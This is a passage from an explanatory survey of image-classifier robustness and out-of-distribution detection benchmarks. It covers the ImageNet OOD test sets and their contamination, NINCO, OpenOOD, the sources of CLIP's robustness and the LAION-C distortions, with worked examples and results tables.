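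The argument depends on the models differing mainly in how much they use the cue. Suppose instead that every network judges half the pictures by background, and the networks differ only in how well they recognise objects. If that skill rises from 70% to 90%, ordinary accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, and accuracy on the second shifted set rises from 40% to 50%. The line slopes upwards even though the cue misleads, and a network that ignored the background would lie far above the line. A rising line is therefore a reason to suspect a benchmark, but not proof that it can't detect reliance on spurious cues. Teney and colleagues' complaint about narrow choices of models also applies here.

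In Colored MNIST, colour is positively correlated with the label in two of the three domains and negatively correlated in the third. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that standard methods did well on the first two and badly on the third. Adding a fourth domain with a positive correlation barely changed the gap, but when the added domain had a negative correlation, accuracy on the worst domain came much closer to the median. Averaging accuracy over the domains would hide most of these differences.

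### Opposite trends inside one average

The same can happen within a single test set. Suppose a stronger model raises accuracy from 60% to 80% on nine-tenths of the shifted pictures but lowers it from 60% to 40% on the rest. Overall accuracy still rises from 60% to 76%, so a plot of the averages shows only the improvement.

Teney and colleagues found real cases of negative correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on shifted images in earlier papers, some of which had given them little emphasis. One team had identified a subset of CIFAR pictures, CIFAR-10-Neg, on which classifiers with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. Another had compared accuracy across subgroups of the data and found a negative correlation among some models and a positive one among others.

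Such subgroups aren't present in every dataset with a linear trend. For the satellite images in *Accuracy on the Line*, the shifted score is accuracy in the worst region of the world, not an average over regions, yet it still rose almost perfectly in step with ordinary accuracy. That rules out a region where better models did steadily worse, but not a smaller group of images within a region.

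## Scene photographs as tests of whether a model notices unfamiliar inputs, from 2021

Since 2021, researchers have also used scenes from SUN to test out-of-distribution detection. A photograph of a vineyard, for example, belongs to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a detector should reject it instead of letting the classifier label it.

### Four sets of unfamiliar images

Most earlier work on detecting unfamiliar inputs used small images and few classes. Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, built a test for classifiers trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They took images from four existing collections and, for three of them, hand-picked categories they believed were not in ImageNet.

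| Set | Selection | Images |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 110 kinds of plant | 10,000 |
| SUN | 50 scene categories, mostly natural, such as iceberg | 10,000 |
| Places | 50 scene categories, mostly natural | 10,000 |
| Textures | the whole collection, 47 kinds of pattern | 5,640 |

SUN and Places are nearly the same test here because they share 38 of their 50 category names. Huang and Li average their results over the four sets, so the two scene sets account for half of the average.

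### Two ways to score a detector

A detector gives each image a score, which should be higher for known classes than for new ones. Here are ten invented scores:

| Images | Scores |
|---|---|
| Known classes | 0.95, 0.90, 0.88, 0.70, 0.40 |
| New classes | 0.85, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen known image scores higher than a randomly chosen new one, with ties counting half. The example has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. The five known images score higher than 5, 5, 5, 4 and 2 of the new images, so AUROC is 21/25 = 84%. Random scores give about 50%, and a perfect detector gives 100%.

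The false-positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95) is the share of new images that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is just low enough to accept 95% of known images. With five known images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold is 0.40. Three of the five new images also score at least 0.40, so FPR95 is 60%.

A single known image can change FPR95 a lot. If the one that scored 0.40 had scored 0.65, FPR95 would fall to 20%, while AUROC would rise only from 84% to 92%.

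Researchers also disagree about which images are the "positives". Huang and Li use the known images. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a suite of detection benchmarks, treats the new images as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of known images that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of the new ones. In the example, that would be 40%, not 60%. AUROC is the same either way.

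### The largest probability and stronger scores

A classifier computes an output o_c for every class c and converts the outputs into probabilities:

p_c = exp(o_c) / Σₖ exp(oₖ)

The usual baseline uses the classifier's largest class probability as the score, but classifiers often assign a very high probability to one class even when the object is of a kind absent from their training data.

The energy score uses the outputs before this conversion:

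S = log Σₖ exp(oₖ)

Suppose a classifier with three classes outputs 10, 7 and 7 for one image and 4, 1 and 1 for another. The largest probability is 91% for both, because it depends only on the differences between outputs. The energy scores are 10.1 and 4.1, and this difference helps detect unfamiliar objects if they tend to produce low outputs for every class.

Huang and Li's own score, MOS, requires some retraining. They divide the 1,000 classes into eight broad groups, such as animals, artefacts and plants, and add a class called "others" to each group. The probabilities within each group add up to 1. For a photograph of a dog, training lowers the probability of "others" in the animal group and raises it in the remaining seven. The score is

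S = −min_g p_g(others)

where g runs over the groups. If the lowest "others" probability is 0.05 for a dog and 0.90 for a vineyard, their scores are −0.05 and −0.90, and the detector can reject the vineyard.

The table gives FPR95 for these scores and for the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's features lie from the average features of the nearest class, adjusted for how much the features normally vary.

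| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 63.7% | 80.0% | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| Energy | 64.9% | 65.3% | 73.0% | 80.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 96.3% | 88.4% | 89.8% | 52.2% |
| MOS | 9.3% | 40.6% | 49.5% | 60.4% |

When a model's largest class probability is used as the score for detecting unfamiliar images, a threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet pictures also accepts 80% of the SUN scenes. The number of classes accounts for much of the difficulty. When Huang and Li trained networks on only 50 ImageNet classes, this baseline's average false positive rate at the 95% threshold (FPR95) was 17.3%, compared with 76.9% for all 1,000. A longer list of classes is probably more likely to include one that resembles the unfamiliar image.

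### ImageNet objects in the test images

These figures assume that none of the test images shows an ImageNet class. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked this in *In or Out?* by visually inspecting 400 random images from each of the commonly used sets for objects from the 1,000 classes, including objects in the background. They left unclear cases out of the count.

| Test set | Content | Images that show an ImageNet class |
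|---|---|---|
| Places | scenes | 59.5% |
| Species | animals, plants and fungi | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | classes from the full ImageNet | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | classes from the full ImageNet | 41.6% |
| COOD | classes from the full ImageNet | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | classes from the full ImageNet | 32.1% |
| 360OpenSetClasses | classes dropped from the 2010 contest | 26.9% |
| Textures | patterns | 25.6% |
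| ImageNet-O | classes from the full ImageNet | 20.2% |
| Textures43 | patterns, without four that match ImageNet classes | 20.0% |
| OpenImage-O | varied photographs | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist | plants | 2.5% |

With samples of this size, the higher rates could be off by about five points. The survey doesn't cover SUN, but SUN probably has a similar problem, since it shares most of its categories with Places.

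Bitterwolf and colleagues distinguish two kinds of contamination. In categorical contamination, the category overlaps with an ImageNet class. Places has a hayfield category and ImageNet has "hay", and a lagoon can count as a seashore or lakeshore, both ImageNet classes. Huang and Li's SUN list also includes hayfield and corn field. In incidental contamination, the category is new but a photograph happens to include an object from an ImageNet class, such as a plane in a picture of the sky.

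Scene photographs can be contaminated with ImageNet classes in two ways. Some ImageNet classes are parts of landscapes, and a scene label describes the place without limiting what else may be in view. SUN's annotated pictures contain 16.8 objects on average. If each object had an independent 5% chance of belonging to an ImageNet class, a picture of one object would be contaminated 5% of the time and a picture of 17 objects 58% of the time. Natural scenes probably contain fewer objects than SUN's average, but the same reasoning applies. Most of the iNaturalist pictures, by contrast, apparently show a plant and little else that belongs to an ImageNet class. Other kinds of picture can be just as contaminated as scenes. Those in the Species dataset are, largely because its biggest group, fungi, overlaps with ImageNet's "mushroom" class.

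### How contamination changes the results

Contamination can lower the better model's score. In one of Bitterwolf and colleagues' examples, a vision transformer confidently identified a pole beside an empty desert road. The benchmark counted this as an error, because "desert road" is supposed to be a new class. A weaker ResNet-50 missed the pole, had low confidence, and got credit for rejecting the photograph.

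If a detector scored every Places photograph that shows an ImageNet object exactly like an ordinary ImageNet picture, and gave all the others lower scores, its AUROC would be about 70%. It would rank ImageNet pictures above the 40.5% of Places photographs that show no ImageNet object and do no better than chance on the rest, which gives 0.405 + 0.595/2. In Huang and Li's experiments, even the largest probability reached 76.8% on Places, and MOS reached 89.1%. These detectors must have given low scores to many photographs that do show an ImageNet object, perhaps because it was small or in the background, and the benchmark counted those scores as correct.

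When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their Places sample, the vision transformer's FPR95 fell by 19.6 points using the largest probability as the score and by 26.3 points using the Mahalanobis score. On Species, it fell by 25.6 and 33.2 points. Both detectors were therefore better than they had seemed before the images were removed, and the Mahalanobis score had a larger advantage.

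### NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a clean replacement called NINCO, for "No ImageNet Class Objects". It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and they inspected every image themselves. To help remember ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they displayed a vision transformer's top five predictions beside each image. They discarded any image with an ImageNet object even partly visible, and all doubtful cases. They also interpreted the class names broadly. For example, Sumatran orangutans don't count as new, because ImageNet's orangutan class lists the general name as well as the Latin name of the Bornean species.

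The table gives FPR95 on NINCO, averaged over its classes. "Full ImageNet" means the network first trained on the version of ImageNet with over 21,000 classes.

| Network | Training | Largest probability | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 classes | 72.4% | 77.9% | 85.9% |
| BiT | 1,000 classes | 78.8% | 82.9% | 83.5% |
| BiT | full ImageNet first | 67.8% | 63.2% | 50.0% |
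| Vision transformer | full ImageNet first | 51.9% | 36.9% | 27.5% |

BiT trained on 1,000 classes is the kind of network Huang and Li used, which helps explain why the Mahalanobis score did so badly in their experiments. When Bitterwolf and colleagues applied the same score to the vision transformer, it gave the best result in their study. Networks trained on the full ImageNet might have seen NINCO's "new" objects before, because the full ImageNet includes many of NINCO's classes. However, Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantial difference in how much this training helped between the classes that overlap and those that don't.

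Some rankings changed between the older sets and NINCO. With the vision transformer, the Mahalanobis score moved into first place, ahead of a method called ViM, and a variant of the Mahalanobis score rose from sixth to second. NINCO also contains different classes, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of contamination. Comparing the same samples before and after cleaning gives better evidence of that effect.

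Only three of the 64 classes are scenes: field road, forest path and sky. The vision transformer wrongly accepted between 22% and 26% of these pictures when the largest probability was used as the score, about half its average over all classes. Scenes without ImageNet objects may therefore be fairly easy to reject, though three classes are weak evidence. The hardest classes closely resemble known ones. Even with the Mahalanobis score, the transformer accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which it often confused with sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it confused with bagels.

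Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested detectors on 17 kinds of simple artificial image, such as stripes and noise. Some detectors that did well on photographs failed badly on these images. With ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, the Mahalanobis score classified every completely black picture as familiar. A covered or broken camera could produce such pictures.

### Near and far classes in OpenOOD

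OpenOOD v1.5 tests about 40 methods under the same conditions. Its ImageNet benchmark leaves out the SUN and Places sets and divides the others into "near" sets (SSB-hard and NINCO) and "far" sets (iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O). Zhang and colleagues grouped the sets by how well detectors do on them, because nearness in meaning is hard to define for 1,000 varied classes. *COOkeD* (2025) instead defines near images as those that differ from the training images only in class, and far images as those that also differ clearly in appearance.

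The table gives AUROC for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. KNN measures the distance from an image's features to those of similar training images. ASH sets most of an image's weaker feature values to zero before computing a score.

| Score | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 76.0% | 85.2% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
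| Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% | 87.6% | 91.2% |
| MOS | 72.9% | 82.8% | 71.5% | 76.4% |
| KNN | 71.1% | 90.2% | 90.6% | 93.0% |
| ASH | 78.2% | 95.7% | 75.3% | 78.5% |

No method does best on every test. ASH is the best of them on ImageNet but scores far below the baseline on CIFAR-10. MOS does worse than the baseline in all four columns, although it had a large lead in Huang and Li's test, which also included iNaturalist and Textures. ASH beats the baseline by more than ten points on ImageNet's far sets but by only about two on its near sets. Training the network with AugMix raises ASH's near score by another four points.

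Contamination remains a problem in this suite. Bitterwolf and colleagues had found ImageNet objects in 41.6% of SSB-hard and about a quarter of Textures, so the near score partly measures whether a detector fails to recognise known objects. NINCO's results, reported separately, are easier to interpret.

### Accepting the fog and rejecting the vineyard

In OpenOOD's standard ImageNet test, every image of a known class comes from ImageNet's validation set, so a detector can reject all foggy photographs with little effect on its score. The full-spectrum setting keeps the same new classes but adds shifted images of the known classes: 10,000 from ImageNet-C, drawn evenly from its corruptions and severities, and all of ImageNet-R and ImageNetV2.

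Suppose the invented example has five more known images, foggy or drawn, with scores of 0.75, 0.55, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25. These score higher than the new images in only 12 of their 25 comparisons, so AUROC falls from 84% to (21 + 12)/50 = 66%. To accept all the known images, the detector has to lower its threshold to 0.25, which raises FPR95 from 60% to 80%.

Zhang and colleagues found this setting a significant challenge for every approach they tested, though training on altered images helped here too. The mix of images also affects what the score measures. If every image counts equally, the 50,000 shifted images outnumber the 45,000 ordinary validation images, and 30,000 of the shifted ones are art and toys from ImageNet-R. Newer methods have not clearly done better. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the proposed method performs about as well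 as similar ones in the full-spectrum tests, and a version of ASH performs best.

*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a stricter test. It has 314 known classes, with images from ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNetV2, and the other 686 ImageNet classes count as new. A detector that responded only to style would wrongly reject drawings of known classes and wrongly accept ordinary photographs of new ones.

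Other researchers want detectors to reject shifted images. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) treats images from ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-ES as inputs that a detector should flag. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that detectors should flag such images because networks can become unreliable on them. This argument has some force for an ordinary ResNet-50, which mislabels about 61% of ImageNet-C's images, but it is much weaker for a model that classifies foggy images accurately. The same detector can score well under one convention and badly under the other, so readers need to know which one applies to interpret its AUROC on ImageNet-C.

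Even when researchers agree on what a detector should flag, its results depend heavily on the test images. *TASTE* (2026) compares detectors on new classes, CIFAR-10-C corruptions, geometric distortions and adversarial examples, and finds that performance varies substantially between datasets and even between types of corruption.

Training a network to detect new classes can make it worse at recognising known ones. In outlier exposure, the network trains on extra images from outside its classes and learns to be uncertain about them. In OpenOOD, this raised AUROC on CIFAR-10's near sets to 94.8%, almost seven points above the baseline. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) also reports better detection for most sets of new classes, but finds that the same training can significantly reduce a ResNet-18's ability to generalise under covariate shift. The network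 may also become uncertain about known classes in unfamiliar conditions, such as a dog in fog.

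## Testing models trained on web-scale data, from 2021

In 2021, Radford and colleagues tested zero-shot CLIP on seven sets of naturally shifted images, on which years of work on training methods had brought few consistent gains. They compared it with a linear probe on the same network and with strong earlier models, including an EfficientNet-L2 that had also been trained on 300 million Google images.

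| Test set | EfficientNet-L2 | CLIP, zero-shot | CLIP, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 88.3% | 76.2% | 85.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | 80.2% | 70.1% | 75.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 84.9% | 77.2% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 74.7% | 88.9% | 84.2% |
| ObjectNet | 68.5% | 72.3% | 66.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 47.6% | 60.2% | 57.4% |
| YouTube-BB, single video frames | 67.7% | 95.2% | 68.7% |

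Zero-shot CLIP was 12 points less accurate than EfficientNet-L2 on ordinary ImageNet but 14 points more accurate on ImageNet-R. Across the seven sets, the zero-shot models narrowed the usual gap between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on shifted ones by up to 75%.

CLIP also had high effective robustness on ImageNetV2, meaning that it scored well above what its ordinary accuracy would predict. A rough line through AlexNet's and PNASNet's scores predicts 64.1% for a model with CLIP's ordinary accuracy of 76.2%. CLIP scored 70.1%, about 6 points more.

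Part of CLIP's lead comes from more suitable class names rather than better image recognition. A standard ImageNet classifier can output only ImageNet's 1,000 labels, so to find people in the YouTube-BB frames, researchers had to combine its scores for "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver". With CLIP, Radford and colleagues could use the label "person". They report that the linear probe, which used ImageNet's labels, did about as well on these frames as zero-shot CLIP restricted to the same labels. Nearly all of the 27-point difference in the last row therefore comes from better class names. On ObjectNet, using that dataset's own names added 2.3 points.

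Fitting the probe to ImageNet's training images raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points but slightly lowered average accuracy under shift. Accuracy improved noticeably only on ImageNetV2, which was built using ImageNet's own procedure. The rough line predicts 75.5% on ImageNetV2 for a model with the probe's ImageNet accuracy, so the probe's effective robustness there was only about 0.4 points. Classifiers fitted to a few examples per class had more effective robustness than the probe but less than zero-shot CLIP. With 16 examples per class, they matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but did worse under shift.

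Radford and colleagues suggest that a zero-shot model can't exploit patterns specific to ImageNet because it has not trained on that dataset. They add that it can still exploit spurious cues that appear in both web images and the test images. They acknowledge that they repeatedly checked CLIP's accuracy on full validation sets while developing it, so these tests influenced the model.

CLIP's robustness advantage may be limited to natural shifts. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) also finds higher effective robustness for CLIP on natural shifts, but generally no improvement over standard models on the rest of its benchmark.

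### Five possible causes

CLIP differed from ImageNet models in several ways. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, the kinds of images, the training captions, the test prompts, and the contrastive loss, which moves the representations of matching images and captions together and those of mismatched ones apart.

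To isolate the effect of captions, they needed images with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of the training images. They trained one ResNet-50 on these captions in the same way as CLIP, and another on the class labels of the same images. Both kinds of model followed roughly the same line under shift, far below CLIP. The best caption-trained model scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 24.0% on ImageNetV2, close to the 23.4% predicted by extending the rough line well below AlexNet's accuracy. Starting with CLIP's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

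They then tried the reverse, keeping varied images but removing most of the language. They used SimCLR, a method that needs no captions, to train a network on YFCC-15M, a set of almost 15 million captioned Flickr photographs. The network learned to give similar features to two altered versions of the same photograph. They fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million photographs whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class, assigning the labels with a simple text search.

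| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average under shift |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then class labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The second model had nearly the same accuracy and similar effective robustness, although its training involved no language model. Its labels still came from captions, but only by matching words.

The remaining causes seem to matter little. In more than a hundred experiments with different prompts, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell, as it does for a classifier that sometimes guesses at random. Networks trained on ImageNet with various contrastive losses but no captions were barely more robust than ordinary ones. Fang and colleagues rely on earlier experiments to assess the effect of the number of images. In those experiments, training on random subsets changed accuracy but not effective robustness.

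They conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the kinds of images it trained on. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) finds the same pattern in a larger group of models. Zero-shot models trained on YFCC-15M, LAION-400M and several other web collections are robust to ImageNet's natural shifts, while those trained on ImageNet photographs with captions are not. It also finds that CLIP models keep significant robustness after fine-tuning on ImageNet, so adapting a model to ImageNet need not remove its robustness as completely as it did for Radford and colleagues' probe.

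There is strong evidence that captions alone don't make a model robust, but weaker evidence that training set size doesn't matter, since even YFCC-15M has less than a twentieth as many images as CLIP's training set. The kinds of images in the training set could affect robustness in two ways. Varied photographs might teach a network features that also work on drawings, or the training set might simply contain drawings.

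Radford and colleagues showed that the choice of training images can greatly affect a model's accuracy on a particular subject. They trained one model on YFCC photographs, which come from Flickr, and another on an equally large sample of their own collection. Average zero-shot accuracy was almost the same, at 29.6% for the YFCC model and 30.0% for the other. But the YFCC model scored 19.9% on a test of bird species, where the other scored 4.5%, and only 3.8% on a test of car types, where the other scored 10.9%. Radford and colleagues suspect that the YFCC model did better on birds because Flickr users photograph a lot of them.

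### Copies of test images in the training data

A web-scale training set may contain the test images themselves. Radford and colleagues looked for such overlaps between CLIP's training images and 35 test datasets. They first compared images using CLIP's own features, but this method matched photographs of two different footballs as near duplicates and missed real duplicates resized with a different program. So they trained a separate network to recognise altered copies of the same image, and inspected its matches by hand to set a threshold for each dataset.

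The median overlap between the test sets and the training data was 2.2%. To estimate its effect, Radford and colleagues subtracted accuracy on the images without a match from accuracy on the whole test set. If 2.2% of the images have copies in the training data, and the model's accuracy is 20 percentage points higher on these than on the others, overall accuracy rises by only 0.022 × 20 = 0.44 points. Most of the measured effects were smaller. The largest was 0.6 points, on the bird test, where 12.1% of the images had a match. A test of recognising countries had a higher overlap, 21.5%, but accuracy rose by only 0.2 points, perhaps because the captions often didn't mention where the picture was taken.

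The images with and without matches can also differ in other ways. In one video dataset, accuracy was apparently 20 points lower on the overlapping images because many of them were black frames between scenes. The researchers also couldn't check how many duplicates their detector missed among 400 million images. The analysis is still good evidence that copying doesn't explain CLIP's scores. CLIP's good results on ObjectNet support this, because ObjectNet's creators took the photographs after Radford and colleagues had collected their data.

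However, a training set can contain no copy of a particular sketch of a whippet and still contain a thousand other sketches of dogs.

### Removing the closest images

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, looked beyond copies to images that resemble the test images in content and style. They used LAION-400M, which is public, unlike CLIP's original training set. For each test image tᵢ, they found the most similar image in a training set D:

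sᵢ(D) = max_{x∈D} s(tᵢ, x)

where s is the cosine similarity between two images' features in a version of CLIP. Its maximum is 1, for features that point in exactly the same direction.

A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 35% of sketches whose closest LAION image had a similarity of only 0.38, and up to 69% of sketches with a near-identical LAION image. This doesn't show that similar training images cause the higher accuracy, because a typical sketch of a dog may be both easier to recognise and more common on the web. The researchers therefore removed images from the training set and retrained CLIP. To save computation, they started from LAION-200M, a version of LAION without duplicates or very similar images. Removing the images most like the test set reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number at random, while removing the 100 million least similar images barely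 reduced it.

In their main experiment, they made LAION as dissimilar to the test images as ImageNet is. For each test image, they

1. found its similarity to the closest ImageNet training image, and
2. removed every LAION image that was more similar than that.

For example, if the closest ImageNet picture to a sketch of a whippet has a similarity of 0.55, every LAION picture with a similarity to the sketch above 0.55 must be removed. Any advantage CLIP still has can't come from training on closer matches.

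CLIP lost accuracy on some of the test sets, but only marginally overall. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that very similar training images don't explain most of its performance, and that some other property of LAION must help. They measured similarity with CLIP's features, which Radford and colleagues had found unreliable for detecting duplicates, so some close matches may have stayed in the training set. But the measure did identify images that mattered to accuracy, as the faster decline in the earlier experiment shows.

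### Removing drawings and paintings

The procedure removed a drawing only if it was very close to a particular test image, so drawings of other subjects stayed in. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) counted them in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They classed images with fine, realistic texture as natural, and sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified texture as renditions. They labelled 19,000 LAION images and 12,000 images from ImageNet and DomainNet test sets by hand, and trained classifiers to sort the rest.

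The table gives the share of renditions in three training sets. The strict setting counts an image as a rendition only if the classifier is confident enough to be right 98% of the time on validation images, so it gives a lower bound on the share.

| Training set | Images | Renditions, strict setting | Renditions, normal setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| LAION-200M | 199.7 million | 7.9% | 13.9% |
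| LAION-200M after the 2023 removals | 187.5 million | 6.4% | 11.8% |

By the strict count, the removals cut the number of renditions in LAION-200M from about 15.8 million to about 12.0 million, leaving about three-quarters of them. A CLIP model using the reduced set was still trained on more than two thousand times as many renditions as an ImageNet model.

For a stricter test, Mayilvahanan and colleagues built LAION-Natural, a set of 57 million images that the strict classifier accepted as natural. They also removed natural images from the rendition test sets and renditions from the natural ones, because such images made up at least 5% of ImageNet-R and several DomainNet sets. CLIP models trained only on LAION-Natural did noticeably worse on renditions. They conclude that much of CLIP's success on drawings and paintings comes from training on drawings and paintings, and that web-scale training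 creates only an illusion of generalisation.

LAION-Natural is also less than a third the size of LAION-200M, which would lower accuracy on every kind of picture. To study this, the researchers also trained models on datasets of different sizes, with different mixtures of natural images and renditions. These models generalised somewhat from one kind of image to the other, so "illusion" seems too strong a word. As well as removing renditions, the strict filter discarded everything ambiguous, such as collages and photographs with large stylised elements, which may have made the natural images less varied. On the other hand, if 2% of the accepted images were wrongly classified, LAION-Natural would still contain about a million images that aren't natural, some of them renditions. With a perfect filter, accuracy on renditions might have been even lower.

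The 2023 and 2024 results are consistent with each other. CLIP can recognise a sketch that is unlike any particular sketch in its training data, but it does so much less well if it has trained on almost no sketches. These results favour the second meaning of Fang and colleagues' conclusion, at least for renditions, but they don't settle why CLIP does well on ObjectNet, which contains only photographs.

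Radford and colleagues had already tested CLIP on an unfamiliar style of image, the handwritten digits of MNIST. They searched its training data and found almost no similar images. Zero-shot CLIP classified only 88.4% of the digits correctly, while a linear classifier trained directly on the pixels reached 92.5%. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve the underlying problem of generalisation and instead relies on training data broad enough to make every test image familiar. However, a linear probe on CLIP's features scored 99.2% on the same digits. Since the features did separate the digits, much of the zero-shot error must have come from matching them to their names.

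### Six artificial distortions

If a web-trained model has seen fog, blur and drawings, a test of its generalisation needs images that are rare even on the web. In LAION-C (2025), Li and colleagues tried to create such images with six deliberately unnatural distortions, each at five levels of intensity.

| Distortion | What the program does | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces each tile of the picture with another image of similar average colour | tile size 4 | tile size 28 |
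| Glitched | moves rectangular regions sideways and separates the colour channels | 4 regions | 20 regions |
| Vertical Lines | redraws the picture as short, bent vertical strokes | 224 sections | 60 sections |
| Geometric Shapes | covers it with squares, circles and stars | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | pastes on small patches of other photographs | 100 patches | 1,200 patches |
| Luminance Checkerboard | makes alternate squares of a 14 by 14 grid lighter and darker | change of 50 | change of 150 to 255 |

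Each distortion disrupts something a classifier might rely on. Vertical Lines and Glitched, for instance, destroy texture, while Mosaic and Stickers add small, recognisable pictures unrelated to the main object. Shapes and stickers hide more than 60% of the object at level 1 and more than 90% at level 5.

The original photographs come from the ImageNet validation set. Li and colleagues grouped 285 of ImageNet's classes into 16 broad ones, such as "dog", "boat" and "tool", because people can't reasonably choose among 1,000 labels. They removed photographs that showed objects from two broad classes and kept 273 per class, which gives 16 × 273 × 6 × 5 = 131,040 distorted images. They evaluated 58 models. They scored each broad class by averaging a model's probabilities for the ImageNet classes within it, so that a class with many subclasses had no advantage.

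### How unfamiliar the distortions are

Li and colleagues give three reasons to think LAION-C is less familiar to models than ImageNet-C. LAION contains images that look like ImageNet-C's, the feature distance is larger for LAION-C (about 70, against about 40 for ImageNet-C), and models score lower on LAION-C even when both tests use the same 16 classes.

Difficulty is weak evidence of unfamiliarity, though, because a picture may also be difficult when the distortion has removed the information needed to recognise it. The difficulty is also partly built in, because Li and colleagues set the highest level of each distortion so that either people or a medium-sized vision transformer would do no better than chance.

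To test how much information the distortions left, they distorted over 336,000 ImageNet training images in the same six ways and fine-tuned a large vision transformer on them. The network had been pretrained on two billion LAION images.

| Distortion | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
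| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

Most of the pictures therefore still contained enough information to classify them. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on Vertical Lines at level 5 from 19.4% to 90.0%. Such a gain is better evidence of unfamiliarity than low scores alone, because further training on a familiar distortion should add much less. Luminance Checkerboard was not very unfamiliar, since the network was right 88% of the time without fine-tuning. At the highest level, Mosaic and Stickers may be too hard for any model. Accuracy on Mosaic reached only 47.7% even after fine-tuning.

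The feature distance is more direct evidence but has limits too. It compares whole collections, so it can't show whether LAION contains a few thousand mosaics or glitched images. It also applies only to LAION, and many of the models had trained on other data. Some had also trained in ways that resembled the distortions. The EVA models, which had the best overall scores, learned by filling in hidden parts of images, and Li and colleagues suggest that this may help when shapes or stickers cover the object. The results only partly support this. The large version of BEiT-v2, which trains in a similar way, scored 43.8% on Stickers, almost twice as much as a CLIP model of similar size. But it scored only 11.8% on Geometric Shapes, where the CLIP model scored 55.4%.

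### Signs of saturation

Li and colleagues argue that ImageNet-C no longer separates the best models. In their tests, average accuracy stayed near or above 60% and fell only slightly as the corruptions became stronger. The 60% figure alone is weak evidence of saturation, because it is not close to the maximum with 1,000 classes. The evidence is clearer on the 16-class version, where accuracy levelled off among the stronger models while their LAION-C scores still varied widely.

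They also report that for nine models trained on LAION, the standard deviation of the scores was about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with about 10 on other well-known tests. This probably overstates how much better LAION-C separates the models. The four LAION-trained models in their main table have average LAION-C scores between 36.4% and 57.3%, a range far too narrow to give a standard deviation of 27 points. That figure seems to include the differences between the five levels of intensity, which affect every model's scores in much the same way.

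ImageNet-C and LAION-C also rank models similarly. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.66. The two tests therefore put about 83% of pairs of models in the same order, since (1 + 0.66)/2 = 0.83. They disagree on the other 17%, which can matter when a researcher has to choose between two strong models.

Models with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary pictures can also score very differently on LAION-C. A medium-sized vision transformer trained on the larger version of ImageNet scored 85.5% on ordinary pictures and 47.1% on LAION-C. Another, first trained on two billion LAION images, scored 85.4% and 36.4%. The second model divides pictures into coarser patches, which may explain the gap, but web-scale training didn't guarantee a better result.

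By 2021, models also scored much higher on the older natural tests. EfficientNet-L2 reached 84.9% on ImageNet-A, where a newly trained ResNet-50 had scored 2.2%. Zero-shot CLIP scored 88.9% on ImageNet-R, leaving later models at most 11.1 points to gain.

### People and models on LAION-C

In earlier laboratory comparisons, people were far better than networks on most distorted pictures. According to Li and colleagues, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) then showed the difference in behaviour narrowing. The repeated comparison involved 19 students, who completed 11,400 trials in a darkened booth. In each trial, a student saw a distorted picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The students practised on different distortions beforehand, so they didn't learn the ones in the test.

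The table gives average accuracy over the five levels. "Best classifier" is the highest score on each distortion among the sixteen image classifiers in the paper's main table.

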